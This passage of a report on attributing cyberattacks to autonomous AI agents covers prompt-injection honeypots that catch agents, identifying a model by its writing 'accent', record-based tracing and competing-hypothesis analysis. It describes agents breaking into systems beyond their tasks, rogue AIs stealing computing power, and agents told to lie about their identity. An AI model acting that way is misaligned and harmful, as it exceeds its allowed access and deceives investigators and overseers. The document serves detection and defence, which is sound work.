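Reworr and Volkov, of the research group Palisade Research, adapted the idea for AI. They put decoy servers on ten internet addresses and hid messages in the text shown to visitors, asking any AI model that read them to run a meaningless command. Planting instructions in what a model reads in order to steer it is called prompt injection. An ordinary bot cannot understand the message, and a person who obeyed it would do so slowly, so a visitor that obeys quickly is probably an AI agent.

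In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts to break in, eight of them by possible AI agents. One visitor that obeyed the servers' instructions often waited more than ten seconds between commands, which suggests it was a person. By December 2025, Palisade Research's public website *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed running totals of 16.6 million attempts, 14 possible agents and three agents confirmed by both tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report more than 21 million attempts for early 2026 but the same numbers of possible and confirmed agents, so more than four million further attempts had produced no new candidate.

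These figures do not show that AI attacks are rare, because the servers mostly attracted opportunistic scanning of low-value targets. An agent sent to steal from a particular ministry would have no reason to visit them. Newer models also recognise hidden messages designed to expose them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used such messages to ask five models to identify themselves. In 30 attempts no agent gave its own name, and in the runs the researchers analysed, every agent called the message a prompt injection while it was still attacking.

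*Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment in which human testers took the bait about 37% of the time, so a visit to a decoy does not by itself show that the visitor is an AI.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose placing decoys beside the things a self-sustaining rogue AI would need, such as clusters of AI chips, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They call this speculative, but think it could be one of the few early warnings available. The prediction in the railway case that a rogue AI would look for powerful chips follows the same logic. Such decoys would have missed OpenAI's agents, which were looking for information about a test. The decoys would also catch thieves and AI systems working for them, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that telling whether an agent is under human control is an unsolved problem.

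A company can use decoys more precisely against its own agents. An agent assigned to review code doesn't need to open model weights, so if it opens a fake weights file, an alarm on the file will show that the agent has strayed or that somebody has hijacked it. The company already knows whose agent it is.

### Traces of a particular model

Pasquini and colleagues also tried to identify the model behind an attack. They named their decoys after "shibboleth", a word whose pronunciation revealed where a speaker came from in the Book of Judges. One decoy was a server that offered passwords for electrical substations. To get them, a visitor had to name the model it was using, supposedly for technical reasons, and then write several short notes justifying the request.

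The notes can help identify the model that wrote them because models differ in wording, organisation and the details they include. Pasquini and colleagues call these differences a model's accent. They collected samples from 15 models and gave the agents seven kinds of attack to carry out, from finding weaknesses to getting in without being noticed. A program then matched each new set of notes to the closest samples. Random guessing would have been right about 7% of the time.

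| Evidence used | Runs in which the program named the right model |
|---|---|
| The declared name only | 84–90% |
| The writing only | 36–54% |
| Both | 90–92% |
| Both, when the agents had orders to lie about their name | 8% |
| Both, when the agents had orders to lie and the program ignored names of models it had no samples of | 79% |

The last two rows come from a smaller test with six models, one decoy and one kind of attack, so they are less reliable. They still show that the writing can identify a model after the declaration has become worthless. A separate decoy identified the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, from technical behavior such as how long the harness waits for a slow reply. The identification was correct in 92% of runs across four harnesses.

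The writing test has the same flaw as a short suspect list. It always chooses the nearest model among those it has samples of, even when the true model is not among them. Outsiders had no access to the internal OpenAI model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not have had samples of its writing. The test would have named some other model, possibly another company's. The declared name is more useful here, because an agent can name a model that nobody has sampled. In a first, small deployment on the internet, the decoys recorded an attempt by DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness made by the same company, and neither the model nor the harness was in the laboratory set.

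Most victims have no such decoy and must work from ordinary logs. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, which identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions from the commands that agents typed. But it had to distinguish only seven models, all attacking in the same scenario, and investigators could not count on such conditions.

Correctly naming the model and harness used in an attack is not enough to establish who was responsible. Analysts at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, identified the model DeepSeek and the harness Hermes Agent in one campaign because the attacker had accidentally left its own files exposed, but anyone can download both. The names may still help investigators link attacks, since an intruder who uses an unusual combination of model and harness once may use it again. If a model is available only through its developer's service, investigators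 can also ask the developer, which has a record of the account that used it.

### Who runs the system, and who pays for it?

An AI agent needs a model and a computer to run it on. Investigators who cannot tell who benefits from an attack can instead ask who runs the system and who pays for its computing power. Several organisations hold records that could help answer these questions, so investigators do not have to guess what an AI might want.

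| Who holds the records | What the records can show | When they are little help |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The account that used the model, its instructions and the model's replies | The attacker runs a downloaded model on its own machines |
| Cloud provider | Who rented the computers, when they started and what they connected to | Somebody has broken into a customer's account |
| Payment firm | Whose card or account paid | The card is stolen, or nobody paid |
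| Police or intelligence agency | The contents of seized servers, and sometimes intercepted traffic | The server is in a country that refuses to cooperate |

In the earlier example, a grain trader's AI agent broke into Norland's port to forecast which ships could use it. Norland's police have copied the logs of the rented server, and the rental company can identify the customer. If the customer is the trader, the developer's records will show that the trader asked for a shipping forecast and that the agent decided by itself to break into the port. Investigators will then have identified the operator and the person who started it, and established that there was no sponsor, without considering the dispute with Estmark.

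Investigators need to know what instructions the AI was given as well as who paid for the computers it used. From the payment records alone, they would have concluded that the trader had ordered a burglary. OpenAI also paid for the computers that attacked Hugging Face, and only the agents' instructions, messages and reasoning showed that the company had not ordered the attack.

These records are hard to get. Steffens told O'Donnell-Welch that police and some agencies can seize servers in their own country and ask other countries' police for help. Security companies see mostly what their products report from customers' machines. Contracts, secrecy rules and privacy law often prevent investigators from sharing the data that the later phases of attribution need. The officials in RAND's exercises wanted a way to trace an AI agent's owner quickly. Smith and colleagues note that the government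 would depend on information from the owners or operators of the affected networks.

A single company may not see enough of an attack to find the attacker. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to divide their work among several companies' models and platforms, so that each company sees only a few requests that look harmless. They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which AI developers and cloud providers would pool signs of malicious agents. It is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 against fraud and scams. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals shared are new to the organisations that receive them. This is good evidence that rival companies will share information about criminals, but weaker evidence that an AI developer would report promptly when its own product is involved.

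They also recommend that operators of power, water and similar services adopt agent identifiers, which are digital credentials that an AI agent would present when it connects. An attacker has no reason to present an honest identifier, but if legitimate agents carried them, investigators could set those agents aside sooner. They might also avoid mistakes like the one in Illinois, where analysts took a contractor's login for a Russian attack.

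### When the computing power is stolen

A rogue AI may not pay for anything it uses. Suppose the agent that took over the railway's servers now runs on the computers of the animation studio it broke into next. Investigators trace an attack on a third victim to the studio and find from records that the studio owns the machines and pays for the electricity. But the studio is a victim too, like Karen, the 84-year-old in Lin's example whose computer George had hijacked. Asking who pays would identify an innocent party, just as asking who benefits would.

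Investigators can then ask who broke into the studio, and repeat the question for each earlier machine, but the chance of success falls with each step. If each victim has a 60% chance of still having useful logs, the chance of tracing an attack back through three victims is 0.6³, or about 22%.

Tracing the agent to its origin may still be worthwhile, because a person or company first started it on a machine where it was allowed to run. That machine's records could identify the developer who was testing the agent, the trader who gave it a task or the navy that built it. If no logs survive from that machine and the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, investigators can describe the agent but not say where it came from.

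With that description, investigators can still warn the owners of large numbers of chips, close the accounts that the agent has stolen and ask cloud providers to look for it. Like the "no-regret" responses that RAND's players preferred, these measures work even if investigators can't name the attacker, whereas sanctions and prosecutions require a name.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Investigators still have to combine the technical evidence and records, and intelligence agencies have a standard method for this. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes an eight-step procedure for controversial questions, which also leaves a record of what the analysts considered. Analysts compare all the explanations at once and pay most attention to evidence against them, whereas people often choose the likeliest explanation and then look for support. Norland's team could apply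 the method as follows.

1. List the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently. The team writes down its four suspects and adds an AI agent that somebody has given an ordinary task.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including things that one would expect but that are missing, such as a ransom demand.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and ask how well that item fits every hypothesis.
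4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not help to distinguish between them.
5. Reach a tentative conclusion by trying to disprove each hypothesis. The likeliest is usually the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that might be mistaken, misleading or forged.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the leading one.
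8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

The team's matrix might look like this.

| Evidence | Estmark | Foreign builder | Gang | Employee | AI agent on an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder copied depth charts and left price sheets | Fits | Against | Against | Unclear | Fits |
| Same campaign reached the fisheries ministry | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Against | Fits |
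| No ransom demand or sale | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Settings in Estmark's language | Fits | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Logins during office hours | Fits | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Against |

Estmark is still the leading suspect because no evidence points away from it. Only the office-hours logins point away from the AI agent, and step 6 shows how weak that evidence is. If the grain trader switched the agent on in the morning and off in the evening, its logins would follow office hours too. Then no evidence would point away from either suspect, and only a language setting, which anyone could fake, would distinguish the two. Following step 8, the team could next check, for example, whether the logins stopped on public holidays that Estmark observes but the other four countries in the time zone do not.

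Step 4 could mislead the railway analysts. Their strangest evidence, the silence combined with the continued theft of computing power, fitted state A, criminals and terrorists all badly. An analyst who applied the step mechanically might delete that row because it counts against every suspect and so hardly distinguishes between them, but it was the best sign that a suspect was missing. Analysts should try to add a hypothesis that explains such a row before they remove it.

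### What the trials found

Controlled experiments have given the method much less support than Heuer's chapter, which calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". Dhami et al. (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a calculable answer. The analysts who had learned the method did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

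In another comparison, analysts who had just learned the method were better than untrained colleagues at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combining several analysts' answers helped much more, cutting the average error by 61%.

The British Cabinet Office teaches intelligence staff its own version of the analysis of competing hypotheses. In an experiment, this version had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the undue influence of the order in which information arrives. The possibility of deception had the greatest effect on how credible participants found a piece of information. An earlier experiment found that the method reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

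The layout of the matrix may matter too. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues gave 161 people the same kind of information in different forms. People who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to show confirmation bias. Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses in columns, did not have this effect. In a second study, most of 62 military analysts did not show the bias, so the method may correct a problem that many analysts don't have.

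These results give little reason to rely on the matrix for accurate probabilities. They are weaker evidence on whether it would help investigators who cannot guess the motive, because the researchers generally supplied the hypotheses, and the railway analysts' mistake was to leave one out. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* proposes repeating the method during the response to a cyberattack, partly to find evidence that would disprove a hypothesis outright. This search is probably the method's most useful feature for investigators, who can look for more evidence, unlike most participants in an experiment.

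### Changing the suspect list

The simplest reform is to put "no human sponsor" on every suspect list. In the railway calculation, adding a rogue AI with a prior of 5% reduced state A's probability from 90% to 50%. But a single entry is too vague, because an AI under test, an agent with an ordinary task and an escaped military agent would leave different evidence. Analysts who wrote only "rogue AI" might imagine a criminal, as the railway analysts did when they wrongly expected it to ask for money. With separate entries, analysts would at least know which records to request.

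The reform has a drawback when a state is guilty. If a government needs to be 75% sure before it confronts state A, the longer list stops it from confronting A whether or not A did it. A guilty state could also add to the confusion by claiming that its AI acted alone. Nobody appears to have tested whether analysts who start with this entry name the right culprit more often.

Analysts cannot calculate the probability of "none of the above", but they can check for signs that it is true. Before announcing a result, they would ask how probable the evidence was if the leading suspect was responsible. In the railway case, that probability was one in fifty for the second piece of evidence, which should have led them to reconsider their list of suspects. The check will sometimes raise a false alarm, since a guilty suspect will do something that improbable in about one case in fifty. It also works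 only with broad descriptions of the evidence, because any intrusion is improbable if an analyst describes it in enough detail.

A third proposal is to weigh motive only after the technical evidence. The order would not matter if people followed Bayes' rule, but they do not. In one experiment on Heuer's method, participants judged new evidence partly by what they already believed, which gives the proposal some support. An analyst who has read about the border dispute may therefore give more weight to a language setting than one who has not. In practice, the victim's identity reveals much of the politics, and a team could hide it only from a few specialists who examine the malware.

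The Olympic Destroyer case is a good argument against strictly barring analysts from considering motive early, because an early look at motive helped Kaspersky's researchers discover that the technical evidence was false. A more modest rule would let analysts use motive to decide what to examine, but require them to write down what the technical evidence shows before they use motive to choose among the suspects. Companies that track clusters of attacks before naming anyone already do something like this, although the Norland team showed that they may have used motive to form the clusters.

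### Asking the developers

When an attack looks automated, investigators could also immediately ask AI developers to check their own systems. After Hugging Face cut off the agents that attacked it, the company took a week to learn whose they were. If it had sent the leading developers a few internet addresses and server names at once, one of them might have found a match sooner. That is uncertain, though, because OpenAI had already seen several warning signs in its own logs without understanding them.

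The question to the developer should be narrow, such as "Did any of your machines contact this address between these dates?" That takes little time to answer and does not require the developer to admit anything about its models. A broader request would make the developer investigate itself, and a company that found something embarrassing might delay its reply. The victim must also show a company that might be responsible how the intruder got in. An independent body, such as the exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose, could hold the victim's and the developer's records and look for matches, but it does not yet exist.

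Most requests would find no culprit. Suppose, using the earlier invented figures, that there are 1,000 serious attacks a year and that rogue AIs carry out ten of them. If every victim asked ten developers and each check took an hour, the developers would spend 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six people, to find at most ten culprits. That is a small burden for companies of their size. It would be much greater if each request stopped a training run or led a newspaper to name the company.

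If developers report finding nothing, that also proves little. The attacker may have used a model from a developer that nobody asked, or one that anyone can download, or a developer may not have kept the right logs. Investigators who treat ten denials as proof that no AI was acting alone would return to their original list of states and criminals more confident but with no better evidence against any of them.
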